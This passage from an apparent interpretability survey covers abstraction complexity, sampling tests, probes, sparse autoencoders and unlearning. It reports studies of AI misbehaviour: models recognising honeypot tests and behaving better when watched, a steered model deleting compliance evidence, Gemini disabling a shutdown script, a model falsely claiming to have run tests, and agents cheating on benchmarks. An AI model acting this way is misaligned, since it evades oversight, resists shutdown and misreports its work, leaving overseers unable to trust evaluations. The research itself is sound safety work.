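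Simas's main example is a vehicle controller with eight sensors, each reading 0 or 1. Six of them have no effect. The other two determine the action:

| First sensor | Second sensor | Best action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Brake |
| 0 | 1 | Steer |
| 1 | 0 | Continue |
| 1 | 1 | Continue |

We can't remove the second sensor, because the first two rows would then look the same although they need different actions.

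Such a system always has a coarsest exact abstraction, which is unique apart from the names of its values. We form it by grouping states that have the same best action, or the same set of tied best actions. The controller's 256 possible readings fall into three groups: brake, steer and continue. Any other exact abstraction only subdivides these groups. But the coarsest one is nearly worthless as an explanation, because it restates the controller's decisions without describing how the controller reaches them.

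Deciding whether even one input can be removed is coNP-complete when the system is given as a compact program rather than a full table of decisions. Simas proves this by turning any logical formula into a system with one extra switch. "Accept" is the only best action unless the switch is on and the formula is false, in which case "reject" ties with it. The switch can therefore be removed exactly when the formula is true for every setting of its variables, and checking that is a standard coNP-complete problem. Wurm shows that for ReLU networks it is also coNP-complete to decide whether a private part of the input can never affect the output.

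Simas's results also separate the difficulty of choosing a set of inputs from the difficulty of checking it. If every combination of input values can occur, exactly one smallest set preserves the decisions, and it contains every input that can change a decision when the others stay fixed. There is no choice to make between sets, but deciding whether this set fits within a given size is still coNP-complete. If some combinations can't occur, there may be several candidates. For example, a controller whose two sensors always read 00 or 11 could use either sensor alone. The size question then rises to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, because it involves both choosing a set and checking it.

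Allowing a small tolerance doesn't avoid the hardness results. If an action counts as acceptable when its score is within ε of the best, the set of acceptable actions doesn't change until ε reaches the smallest gap between a best action and a worse one. In Simas's hardness proofs this gap is at least 1, so the problems are just as hard with any tolerance below 1.

A larger tolerance can allow a rule that uses fewer inputs. In the controller, the smallest gap between the best action and the others is 2, which occurs when the sensors read 01 and steering is best. If an error of 2 were acceptable, braking would also be acceptable there, and a rule that used only the first sensor could always choose an acceptable action. This rule meets a weaker standard than Simas's, because Simas requires the remaining inputs to determine the whole set of acceptable actions. Whether the weaker standard is good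 enough depends on what happens when a vehicle brakes instead of steering.

### Eleven blocks or fifteen

Simas also audited a decision tree trained to classify handwritten digits. A decision tree classifies an input by applying a series of simple tests to it. Each image consists of 16 blocks, each at one of four levels of darkness. Simas asked how many blocks are needed to recover the tree's predictions, whether or not they are correct.

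On 510 distinct images that the tree had not seen in training, 11 blocks were enough, and five different sets of 11 worked. When Simas allowed all 4¹⁶ possible images, about 4.3 billion, the smallest set had 15 blocks and was unique. For each of the four blocks in this set that were missing from the selected set of 11, Simas found two images that differ only in that block but receive different predictions. The circuits that Hadad and colleagues certified also grew when they had to work on more inputs.

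Many of the 4.3 billion images look nothing like handwriting, so a user who only sees real digits might reasonably prefer the set of 11. But the 510 images don't guarantee that this set will work on the next real digit. Simas points out that a claim about all plausible images would need its own audit, and someone would first have to define "plausible".

The tree's structure made the full audit possible. The tree has 121 leaves, or end points, and each leaf gives a single prediction for a box of block values. Checking whether a block is removable only requires comparing pairs of boxes, and there are at most 7,260 pairs. A ReLU network also divides its inputs into regions where it behaves simply, but the number of regions can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

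### The cost of approximate abstraction

These results are about decisions, whereas a causal abstraction must also predict the effects of interventions inside the network. Beckers and colleagues prove two results about the drawbacks of working with approximate abstractions. They ask whether we can split the approximation into two simpler steps. In deriving the ideal gas law, for example, physicists first pretend that particles collide without friction, which is slightly false, and then replace the particles' energies with a temperature, which summarises them exactly.

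For a network, the corresponding question is whether the coarse account is exactly true of some altered network with the same variables but different equations. Beckers and colleagues show that if such a network exists, we can verify a correct guess of it in time polynomial in

(number of allowed interventions) × (number of possible inputs).

In one easy case, each low-level variable belongs to at most one high-level variable. A suitable altered network then always exists, and we can construct it in time polynomial in the same product without guessing. The theorem doesn't limit how much the altered network differs from the original.

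The running time is polynomial in the number of inputs multiplied by the number of interventions, but that product can be very large. For 1,000 listed sentences and 50 interventions, it is 50,000. But there are 2⁷⁸⁴ possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, so the running time for covering all of them is polynomial in a number that grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

Both results also take the coarse model and the alignment map as given. They bound the running time of one later step, so they don't show whether finding an abstraction is hard. A literature search found no theorem from 2026 or earlier on the complexity of finding a causal abstraction of a neural network. The claim that coarse explanations are easier to find than minimal circuits is therefore unproven, as is the opposite claim.

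### Choosing the map

The example with 20 modules assumed that the modules already existed. There are about 10¹⁶⁹ ways to divide 144 heads into 20 groups, far more than there are sets of heads. That number alone doesn't make the problem hard, as road maps show, but someone still has to find a good grouping. Wang and colleagues' seven classes of heads form only 128 sets, which a computer could test in moments, but to define the classes they first had to find the 26 heads and work out what each one did.

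Sutter and colleagues showed that the existence of a perfect alignment map is informative only if we restrict the maps, for instance to rotations. That restriction brings back a search that might fail, because researchers usually train the rotation step by step, with no guarantee of reaching the best one. A low score could mean that the hypothesis is false or that training missed the right rotation. A high score on new inputs is easier to interpret, as long as the map is too simple to do the task itself.

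*Learning Causal Abstractions of Linear Structural Causal Models* (2024) covers models in which each variable is a weighted sum of others. It proves that an abstraction must group the relevant low-level variables into separate blocks that follow the causal order of the high-level variables. It also gives an exact condition on the weights for one model to be an abstraction of another. A researcher can use these rules to discard many maps between the two models without testing them. But neural networks have nonlinear steps between their weighted sums, so the theorem doesn't apply to a whole network.

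### Testing a sample

The cheapest way to avoid checking every input is to test a random sample. A short calculation gives the earlier figure of 3,000 tests. If an account fails in a share p of cases, the probability that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

gives p ≈ 0.001. A researcher who runs 3,000 tests without a failure can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.1%. One failure in 3,000 raises the limit to about 0.16%.

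The researcher gives up any guarantee about rare cases. If the model answered a billion similar requests, a failure rate of 0.1% would mean a million errors. Lowering the limit on the failure rate to 0.01% takes about 30,000 tests. The result also covers only the distribution that the tests came from, and jailbreak writers look for inputs outside it.

The choice of interventions matters as much as the choice of inputs. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, tested a digit classifier after removing half of the 512 neurons in one layer. Each test replaced some of the remaining neurons' activity with their activity on another image, in both the original and the reduced network, and compared the two networks' answers. The networks agreed in 99.0% of tests when each neuron had a 10% chance of replacement, but in only 68.9% when the chance was 50%. Reporting only the first figure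 would mislead readers about how the reduced network responds to larger changes.

The calculation above also requires the researcher to fix the number of tests in advance. Someone who checks the results every hundred tests and stops when they look good has many chances to stop on a lucky result. Asiaee divides the permitted 5% risk of error among all possible stopping points, so the researcher can stop at any time. In the simplest version, the first test gets about 3%, the second about 0.8%, and so on, with the total never exceeding 5%.

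This protection can require many tests. With the milder replacements, it took 1,141 tests to establish that the two networks agree at least 90% of the time. A version that needs fewer tests when results vary little took 64. In GPT-2 small, Asiaee patched between 3 and 13 heads from clean sentences into corrupted ones. The same version needed 102 to 118 tests to show that each set of heads restores at least 90% of the indirect object behaviour on average. Even with an average this high, the patch may do little on some sentences.

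Researchers can direct more of their tests at suspected failures and then reweight the results so that the estimate still describes the original distribution. Asiaee found that this works better for discovering failures than for confirming an explanation that is already good, and in one case it roughly doubled the number of tests needed for confirmation. A researcher could also use Li and colleagues' method to find a group of inputs where the explanation works well, limit the claim to that group, and draw a new sample from it.

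A contrived alignment map could still pass every test. Asiaee notes that sampling can estimate a score reliably without showing that the score captures the right causal structure.

### Using structure that someone has already found

Sometimes we know enough about how a system works to check every input without running it on each one. In Simas's controller, the formula for scoring the actions contains only the two hazard sensors, so reading it is enough to see that the other six are removable, whatever their readings.

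Symmetry can save even more work. In the earlier example of 100 heads that each add 0.2 to a refusal score, the heads are interchangeable, so only the number of active heads matters. That leaves 101 cases to check instead of about 10³⁰ combinations. Simas gives a similar shortcut for systems whose parts interact only in small, overlapping groups. If the groups form a tree, it is enough to run a small check on each group and pass the result to the next.

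The user has to find this structure and prove it is there, and Simas's running times don't include that work. Trained heads are unlikely to contribute exactly equal amounts, so a proof that relies on perfect symmetry would fail for most real networks. A failed check doesn't show whether the input is removable, so Simas's audit can return a proof, a counterexample or no verdict.

Some very simple networks have enough structure to make verification tractable. Wurm notes that if every neuron just passes on its weighted sum, with no nonlinear step, all the verification problems in earlier studies are in P. But such a network can compute only linear functions, so language models need the nonlinear steps that make checking hard. With compact proofs, mentioned earlier, researchers try to get the structure that language models lack from an explanation of the network.

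### Starting coarse and refining

A coarse model can make checking faster if we build it so that its errors have known limits. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, do this for explanations of image classifiers. They look for a set of pixels that is enough to determine the classifier's answer, even if every other pixel changes slightly. Proving this for a large network is slow, so they first merge neurons that behave similarly. For each class, the smaller network outputs a range that always contains the original network's score.

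If the lowest score for the right class is above the highest score for every other class, the pixels are enough to guarantee that class in the smaller network and therefore in the original. If the ranges overlap, the cause may be the original network or the merging of neurons. The algorithm then looks for an altered image that might change the answer and tries it on the original network. If the original's answer changes, the pixel under test has to stay in the explanation. Otherwise, the algorithm separates some of the merged neurons and tries again.

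Bassan and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified network that has three inputs, three hidden neurons and two classes, where class 2 is correct.

| Inputs held fixed | Hidden neurons | Class 1 score | Class 2 score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | All separate | 15 to 22 | 46 to 55 | Enough |
| 2 and 3 | All merged | 12 to 28 | 31 to 59 | Enough |
| 3 | All merged | 4 to 28 | 17 to 59 | Undecided |
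| 3 | Two merged | 8 to 22 | 37 to 55 | Enough |

The fully merged network is precise enough to prove that inputs 2 and 3 together determine the answer, but too coarse to prove that input 3 alone does. Separating one neuron makes the second proof possible.

On real images, the method reduced average computing time by 41% for handwritten digits, 36% for small photographs and 56% for traffic signs. Explaining one traffic sign still took nearly three hours, down from six and a half, but each explanation came with a proof that it was enough to fix the classifier's answer. Anchors, an older method that relies on sampling, took about a second or less per image but gave no such proof, and only 25% of its explanations for digits and 3% of those for photographs were enough.

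The method finds pixels, not circuits, that explain one prediction, and the proof covers only small changes to one image. Researchers might be able to adapt the method to circuits, which Hadad and colleagues already certify with verifiers, but only in networks small enough for a verifier to handle.

If the algorithm runs to the end, it returns the same pixels as the slower search on the full network, and none of them can be removed. A user with less time can stop early and get a set of pixels that is certain to be enough, though some may be unnecessary. After 100 seconds, the average explanation of a digit had 204 pixels, compared with 409 for the standard search.

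## Explanations for detecting, steering and auditing

Nobody can yet give such proofs for a large language model, but companies still have to decide whether to release their models. Explanations that are far from complete sometimes help them decide. In 2025, Anthropic audited the internals of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it. The researchers found that some of the model's test results were less trustworthy than they seemed, although they did not find a circuit, minimal or otherwise.

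### A perfect score on the honeypots

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes 100 "honeypots", invented scenarios that tempt the model to do something wrong. In one, the model works as a company's assistant and reads emails saying that a compliance scan could soon expose its misconduct, and that file deletions won't be logged during a maintenance window. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, took the bad action in about 11% of the scenarios, while Sonnet 4.5 took it in none.

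In over 80% of the scenarios, however, Sonnet 4.5 wrote that the situation looked like a test. Models rarely misbehave after writing this, so the perfect score might show only how the model acts when it recognises a test. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside tester, similarly could not rule out that test recognition partly explained the low rates of deception it measured.

A model might recognise a test without mentioning it, so discarding the replies that mention a test would not solve the problem. Anthropic's researchers therefore trained a sparse autoencoder on the activity of a middle layer and compared an early version of the model with the finished one. The feature whose activity grew most on the honeypot prompts was one for fake or suspicious content.

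They then collected 14 directions in the model's activity that might help to represent "this is a test". Ten were sparse-autoencoder features, and four came from pairs of prompts. For one pair, the researchers ran the model on a sentence saying that the assistant was undergoing testing and on another saying that it was talking with a user. They subtracted the activity at the last token of one from the other:

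v = h(testing) − h(talking with a user).

To inhibit a direction, they subtracted a multiple of it from the model's activity h at every token, giving

h′ = h − c·v,

and let the model write its reply. If c is too small, nothing changes, and if it is too large, the model writes nonsense. The researchers adjusted the strength by trial and error to get a large effect without much nonsense.

| Model | Honeypots with a misaligned action |
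|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, unaltered | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.5, with one of the 14 directions inhibited | 0–5% for most directions, 8–9% at most |
| Sonnet 4.5, perturbed along one of ten random features | 0% |
| Sonnet 4, unaltered | About 11% |

In the scenario with the compliance scan, the unaltered model refused to delete the evidence and did not mention a test. With the direction v inhibited, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. This suggests that recognising a test can affect the model's behaviour even when its reply does not reveal that recognition.

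### What the controls rule out

The random features are a control for the possibility that steering the model strongly enough in any direction makes it misbehave. They had the same size as the other sparse-autoencoder features, but the researchers scaled the four directions from prompt pairs differently, so the comparison is less exact for those four. The 8–9% figure is also the highest of 14 results, so the same direction would probably have a somewhat smaller effect on new prompts.

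A harder objection is that the direction v might combine a direction for "this is a test" with one for ethical conduct. Subtracting v would then weaken both, and misconduct could rise even if test recognition had no influence on it. Comparing v with random features can't rule this out, because those features probably contain neither direction. Anthropic can't rule it out, but considers it unlikely because the prompt pairs don't mention good or bad behaviour. Researchers could test this by measuring a direction for ethical conduct separately, removing that part from v, and repeating the experiment.

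The researchers also don't know how the effect works. Recognising a test may simply make the model's ethical principles more prominent, and they found no evidence of a strategy to deceive the testers. But the altered model deleted the files without first reasoning about it in writing, which is unusual, so the intervention may just have damaged its reasoning. The system card suggests that circuit-finding methods might show how the effect works.

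The effect also varied between tests. On 50 prompts about sabotaging research, inhibition raised misconduct from zero to a few percent, while the older Sonnet 4 misbehaved on over 40% of them. On a test about financial crime, misconduct stayed at zero throughout. So test recognition seems to account for some of the model's improvement but not all of it. The honeypots closely resembled scenarios from the model's training, which makes them a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. The 8% figure is also not an estimate of how often the released model misbehaves, because nobody uses that model with a direction subtracted.

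This partial account was useful for deciding how far to trust the test results. It showed that the zero result was too good to take at face value, and that the released version was no worse than earlier Claude models even under the most damaging inhibition. A list of the components that recognise tests would not have changed either conclusion. An engineer who wanted to train the model to behave the same in tests and in real use would need the mechanism more.

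### What a successful probe shows

To detect something inside a model, researchers often use the simplest kind of probe, a linear one. It computes

p = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the activity at some point in the network, w gives each entry of h a weight, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training sets w and b from labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests. As with the earlier probes on BERT, success on new examples shows that the activity carries the label, not that the model uses it.

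Anthropic had this problem when it checked whether its features matter when nothing is inhibited. The researchers took ten replies to each honeypot from an early version of Sonnet 4.5 and used the activity of four features to predict which replies mentioned a test. The predictions were modestly accurate, but the researchers measured the activity partly on the replies themselves, so the features could have been responding to the words "this is a test" after the model had written them.

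The researchers then repeated the analysis using only activity from the prompts, before any reply. The prediction got weaker but stayed better than chance. The reply can't have caused this earlier activity, but both could have a common cause. For example, an implausible prompt might activate the features and separately make the model mention a test. Inhibiting a feature tests for causation more directly, while the prediction shows how much the feature's natural variation matters. Here, that variation explained only a small part of the differences between replies.

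A probe can flag harmful requests if its output rises when a request is harmful, even if the direction it reads has no causal role in the model. But the probe may have learned a cue that accompanies harm only in the training data. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found such a cue in their data in 2025. The harmful examples were all instructions, and only the harmless ones included questions. A probe could have scored well by detecting question marks, and then failed on harmful questions.

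### Sparse autoencoders on a practical task

The DeepMind team wanted to know whether sparse autoencoders could help with a task people already care about. They chose detecting harmful requests to the language model Gemma 2 9B, including those disguised by jailbreaks. They expected that a probe built on a few interpretable features would not rely on misleading cues and so would work better on unfamiliar prompts.

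They trained on 4,046 prompts, with four jailbreaks among the harmful ones. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. The validation set had 1,014 prompts of the same kind. A third set of 3,850 prompts came from different sources and included two new jailbreaks and new types of harmless prompts that looked harmful.

Smith and colleagues scored each probe by its AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt gets a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. An ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation sets and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A single sparse-autoencoder feature could not fit the training set. About 20 features together fit it and did well on the validation set, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts.

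To test whether the autoencoders lost information, the team also trained linear probes on the activity the autoencoders reconstructed from their features. The table shows how much worse these probes performed than a probe on the original activity.

| Autoencoder | Training prompts | Similar new prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Further trained on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

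The lost information made little difference until the autoencoders were given a different kind of prompt. Smith and colleagues could not tell why. "Harmful intent" may not be a combination of just a few concepts, or the autoencoders may have learned the right concepts badly. Their features may also have captured misleading cues just as well as the real signs of harm.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the autoencoders, because the team had used one to discover the question-mark cue and then removed that cue before training the probes. Otherwise, the linear probe would presumably have learned it. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tried many more datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* and found that simpler methods could discover such cues about as well. Their post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes repeated disappointments, in which an apparent advantage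 for autoencoders vanished once they found a strong simple method to compare against.

Researchers usually judge a sparse autoencoder by how accurately it reconstructs the network's activity for a given number of active features. That score can be high even when the features are wrong. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from known features and trained four kinds of autoencoder on it. Three of the four explained about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the true features.

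In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders are weak for acting on a concept the researcher can already name, but strong for finding concepts nobody thought to look for. This could reconcile the good and bad results. The Sonnet 4.5 audit fits this view well, because the autoencoder drew attention to the growing features for fake content, and once the researchers knew what to look for, a subtraction between two sentences also gave them usable directions.

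### The case for pragmatic interpretability

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had given up on near-complete reverse-engineering of networks. It now aims for partial understanding that helps make powerful AI safe, and it used the Sonnet 4.5 audit as its main example. The team summarized the audit less carefully than Anthropic did, saying that the model deliberately chose the ethical action in order to pass, which the audit did not establish.

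The team's central proposal is to test research on proxy tasks, which are measurable problems on today's models, chosen so that success would be real evidence of progress towards a more distant goal. If the goal is to catch a model that schemes against its developers, for instance, researchers can train a model to have a hidden aim and see whether colleagues who don't know the aim can find it. The task has to resemble the goal closely. If the test model writes "I should lie now" before it lies, a lie detector could get a perfect score by spotting that sentence and still miss every model that lies without writing it.

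By this standard, the team judged that it had wasted time. It spent much of 2024 improving the reconstruction scores of sparse autoencoders without knowing how low the error had to be for any purpose. It learned far more from trying to use them, as in the work on harmful requests, and then made autoencoder research a lower priority. The team still considers them good tools for discovery.

It also advises researchers to try the simplest method first. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that the cause was a conflict between its instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When they added that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they did not need to examine its internal activity.

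Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that this way of choosing projects steers people away from important science. He argued that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their discoveries would be useful, and that they would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to be useful within ten years. He sees the proposal as part of a wider tendency in AI safety to look for small improvements and give up on understanding intelligence.

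One commenter replied that most progress comes from small improvements, and that one can believe such improvements will greatly reduce the risk without expecting any of them to solve the whole problem. Another pointed out that curiosity had also driven AI development and so had helped create the danger. Ngo answered that deep learning had advanced by pursuing measurable scores instead of trying to understand thought.

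The DeepMind team accepts that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs and wants some people to keep doing it. But the team claims that interpretability already has too much undirected research because researchers enjoy it, though it admits that the balance is hard to measure. It recommends exploring freely for a limited time, often about two weeks, and then checking whether the results help with any task.

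The team's own example gives Ngo some support. By its account, the Anthropic group behind the Sonnet 4.5 audit likes to explore a puzzling behaviour freely and finds objective tasks helpful mainly for checking its conclusions at the end. This suggests that a practical test matters more for deciding whether to believe a result than for deciding what to study. The example doesn't settle whether complete reverse engineering, which the next section discusses, would be worth the effort.

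### Reading activity as text

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes a newer kind of audit. The audit used a natural language autoencoder, which turns the model's activity at one token into a description in ordinary words. Another Claude model read transcripts alongside these descriptions and looked for conflicts between them. It then grouped its findings, and people reviewed the groups.

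In one case, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that its second version "wins decisively" in tests the model had run, although it could not run code in that session. The descriptions of its activity at the words "wins decisively" included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session". In another case, the model gave good advice throughout a long emotional-support conversation, while the descriptions called the conversation a graded exercise, although nobody had mentioned grading.

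The descriptions are useful leads, but they are weaker evidence than the experiments on Sonnet 4.5. Anyone who read the game transcript could tell that no code had run, so the description may reflect that fact even if it didn't influence what the model wrote. The system card reports no experiments that changed the activity in these cases and observed the effect. The findings also can't show how common such cases are, because monitoring had already flagged the transcripts, which came mostly from an early version of the model. Anthropic concluded that none of them indicated a significant problem with the model's aims.

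Anthropic used similar readings to score audit transcripts of its next model, Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that a judge model rated each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant the readings connected test recognition to a specific choice. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1.

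cheema objects that the score gives neither the size nor the direction of the effect on behaviour. This is a serious gap, because recognising a test can work both ways. The audit of Mythos 5.1 included cases where the descriptions suggested that the model was treating its surroundings as fake, and it took an unauthorised action anyway. Without an experiment, nobody can use the 43% to correct the model's measured rate of misconduct upwards or downwards.

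*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured an effect with a much simpler experiment, which added one line to a honeypot prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a few days and needed no access to the model's internals. However, it covers only one environment, and it shows how the model behaves when told it is being tested, not how often it recognises a test unaided. Adding the line also can't make the model treat a test as real, which was the purpose of inhibiting directions in Sonnet 4.5.

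### Judging a partial account

Whether a partial explanation is good enough for one of these tasks depends first on the decision it will inform. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a probe flags 99% of harmful requests and 0.1% of harmless ones. Among a million requests, it will catch 99 of the 100 harmful ones and raise about 1,000 false alarms. The probe may be fine for choosing which requests a person should review, but it would be a bad basis for closing accounts automatically. AUROC alone isn't enough to judge this, because it doesn't specify a threshold or reflect how rare harmful requests are.

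The account also has to outperform the best simple method that someone could use instead. Researchers then need to test it on held-out data that differs from the training data in the way real use will. If Smith and colleagues had checked only new prompts similar to the training data, the loss from reconstruction would have looked negligible. Finally, researchers should say in advance what change in the inputs would make the account fail, and watch for that change. The table applies these steps to three of the tasks above.

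| Decision | Baseline | Held-out test | Shift that would break the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a request to a human reviewer because a probe flags it | A language model that reads the request | Kinds of jailbreak that are absent from the training data | Attackers write prompts designed to evade the probe |
| Trust a test result less because the model recognises tests | Adding a line that announces the test | New scenarios, with the direction and its strength fixed beforehand | More realistic tests, in which the model responds to different cues |
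| Reject a reported result because a reading of the activity calls it invented | A log of the tools the model used | Reports that the researchers already know to be true or false | Sincere mistakes, where nothing in the activity marks the report as false |

Retraining the model can make any of these explanations inaccurate, even if the inputs stay the same. When Anthropic inhibited test-related directions in an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, misconduct rose much more than it did in the finished model, in some cases above Sonnet 4's rate. Measurements from one version therefore can't replace an audit of the next.

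## Explanations for removing a behaviour or ruling it out

An auditor can often use an explanation that covers only part of a mechanism. An engineer needs a more complete one to remove a behaviour, such as revealing someone's private phone number, so thoroughly that nobody can restore it. A safety team also needs a more complete explanation to show that a model will never behave that way.

### Cutting every route

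Suppose a model can produce a certain phone number by any of three separate routes. The first needs only component A, the second needs both B₁ and B₂, and the third needs C₁, C₂ and C₃. A is the smallest sufficient circuit, but if we delete it, the model can still produce the number by either of the other routes.

| Components deleted | Routes still intact | Does the model reveal the number? |
|---|---|---|
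| A | Second and third | Yes |
| A, B₁, B₂ | Third | Yes |
| C₁, C₂, C₃ | First and second | Yes |
| A, B₁, C₁ | None | No |

To stop the behaviour, the engineer has to delete at least one component from each route. Adolfi and colleagues call such a set a necessary circuit, meaning that it shares at least one component with every sufficient circuit. Hadad and colleagues call it a blocking set. The smallest necessary circuits here have three components, and there are 1 × 2 × 3 = 6 of them. Any of the six is a good list of what to delete, but it is a poor description of how the second and third routes work because it includes only one component from each.

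If all three routes ended in the same component D, D alone would be a necessary circuit. Adolfi and colleagues also describe necessary circuits as the neurons that all minimal sufficient circuits share. This description fits D but not the original example, where the routes share no components and necessary circuits still exist.

Without a size limit, the task would be trivial, because deleting the whole network removes every behaviour. The engineer wants a small set to preserve the model's other abilities. Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding a necessary circuit within a size limit is NP-hard, both for one input and for all possible inputs. The problem stays hard in shallow networks with few inputs and outputs, and the kinds of approximation they ruled out for sufficient circuits fail here too.

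Even if deleting a proposed set stops the behaviour, the set may not be a necessary circuit. The rest of the network might contain a fourth route that another component suppresses, and later training that weakened that component could bring the behaviour back.

### Does it help to know where a fact is stored?

Engineers usually estimate where a model stores a fact and then change the weights there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether locating a fact helps with editing it. They took 652 facts that the language model GPT-J knew, such as that Paris is in France. To locate each fact, they added noise to the subject ("Paris"), which lowered the probability of the right answer, and then restored the original activity a few MLP layers at a time to see where the probability recovered. Separately, they used an editing method called ROME to make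 the model give a false answer by changing a single layer.

Where the tracing located a fact barely predicted where an edit would work. At the layer ROME normally edits, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was −0.13. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Much of the effect of layer probably comes from the last layer Hase and colleagues tested, since ROME scored above 96% on average at all the others. But they also found that tracing results barely predicted success with other editing methods and models.

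This is less strange if we distinguish overwriting a fact from erasing it. An edit succeeds if it makes the new answer score higher than the old one at the output, and edits in many parts of the network can do that while the old fact remains in the weights.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) therefore used tougher tests of erasure in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. They edited facts about which sport an athlete plays, then asked for the sport in a multiple-choice question. They also retrained the model on half of the edited facts to see whether the other half came back. Edits to the MLP layers that look up the athlete's sport withstood both tests better than edits to the components with the largest effect on the output. Guo and colleagues suggest that these high-effect components often include shared machinery for turning a looked-up fact into an answer. Removing that machinery, like removing component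 D in the example, stops the usual answer but leaves the fact in the model, where it may still be read out another way.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, tested how much it helps to know exactly where a model stores the facts to be removed. They taught two language models facts about invented authors by updating only a random tenth of the vectors that MLP neurons write to the residual stream. They then tried to remove the facts by changing either that tenth or a different random tenth. With four removal methods, changing the tenth used in training did not give a significantly better balance between forgetting those facts and keeping others.

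*LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) reached a more favourable conclusion. The researchers stored invented people's personal details in randomly chosen weights, then measured how well each removal method's changes picked out those weights, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. SimNPO, the best existing method at suppressing email addresses, scored 0.515. An "oracle" method, which was given the weights' locations, scored 0.915 and suppressed the addresses about as well. The researchers then trained each model on other people's details and prompted it repeatedly for the deleted ones. The oracle's model leaked the fewest email addresses, though SimNPO's was equally resistant to leaking numerical details such as phone numbers.

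The two studies are compatible, because Lee and colleagues measured the models' outputs immediately after removal, while the oracle's advantage appeared mainly after retraining. But the oracle also used a different removal method from the approaches it was compared with, so its advantage may not come from location alone. A cleaner test would apply the oracle's method to a random set of weights of the same size and then retrain that model too.

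Both studies also placed the facts artificially, and Boglioni and colleagues concede that ordinary training may spread a fact too widely for anyone to locate it. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) provides some evidence from facts that models learned in the ordinary way. It reports that common removal methods barely change the vectors that encode a concept, while directly ablating those vectors removes the knowledge and makes it harder for attackers to recover.

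Skills have received less attention than facts, partly because it is easier to measure whether an edit to a single fact worked, as *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) points out. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that ablating particular attention heads can remove particular capabilities. But the study aimed to locate capabilities rather than erase them reliably, so it is weak evidence that they would stay removed.

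### Deciding the location in advance

Developers can avoid the search by controlling where the model learns something. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, set aside some attention heads and MLP neurons for knowledge they planned to remove. Their method treats three kinds of training text differently:

1. text labelled for removal updates only the reserved parameters;
2. text labelled as safe runs with the reserved parameters set to zero, so the model learns to manage without them;
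3. unlabelled text updates everything.

After training, the method permanently sets the reserved parameters to zero. In effect, the aim is to make those parameters a necessary circuit for the unwanted knowledge.

Shilov and colleagues tested their method on biology, using a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. An attacker needed 92 million tokens of biology text to restore the model's normal performance on the subject, compared with 13 million after RMU, a method that removes knowledge from a finished model. The attacker also needed 92 million tokens when biology and related subjects were left out of the training data, but Shilov and colleagues' method kept more of the model's other knowledge for the same loss of biology knowledge. In tests on smaller models, unlabelled examples of the unwanted material still mostly updated the reserved parameters, so the method tolerated labelling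 mistakes. The method needed about 6% more computation to reach the same general ability.

This works only if developers know before training what they want to remove. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies the same approach during later training, on models with up to 32 billion parameters. For existing models, *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) recommends treating the estimated location as one piece of evidence about which weights to change.

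### What it takes to rule a behaviour out

We can show that a model can reveal the phone number by finding one route that works on one input, but to show that it can't, we have to rule out every route on every input the claim covers. An account of one route, however small or faithful, doesn't rule out the others. The explanation therefore has to be complete and cover enough inputs to support the claim.

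An explanation used to rule out a behaviour doesn't have to describe everything in the network, as long as it establishes a limit on what the rest can do. Suppose a model reveals a secret number only when a score reaches 10, and we can prove that the components in our explanation never contribute more than 7. If the remaining components can add at most 2, the model will never reveal the number. If they could add 4, we can't rule out that it will, even if they add only 0.1 on average. A circuit that matches the network to within a small average error is therefore not enough to rule out the behaviour.

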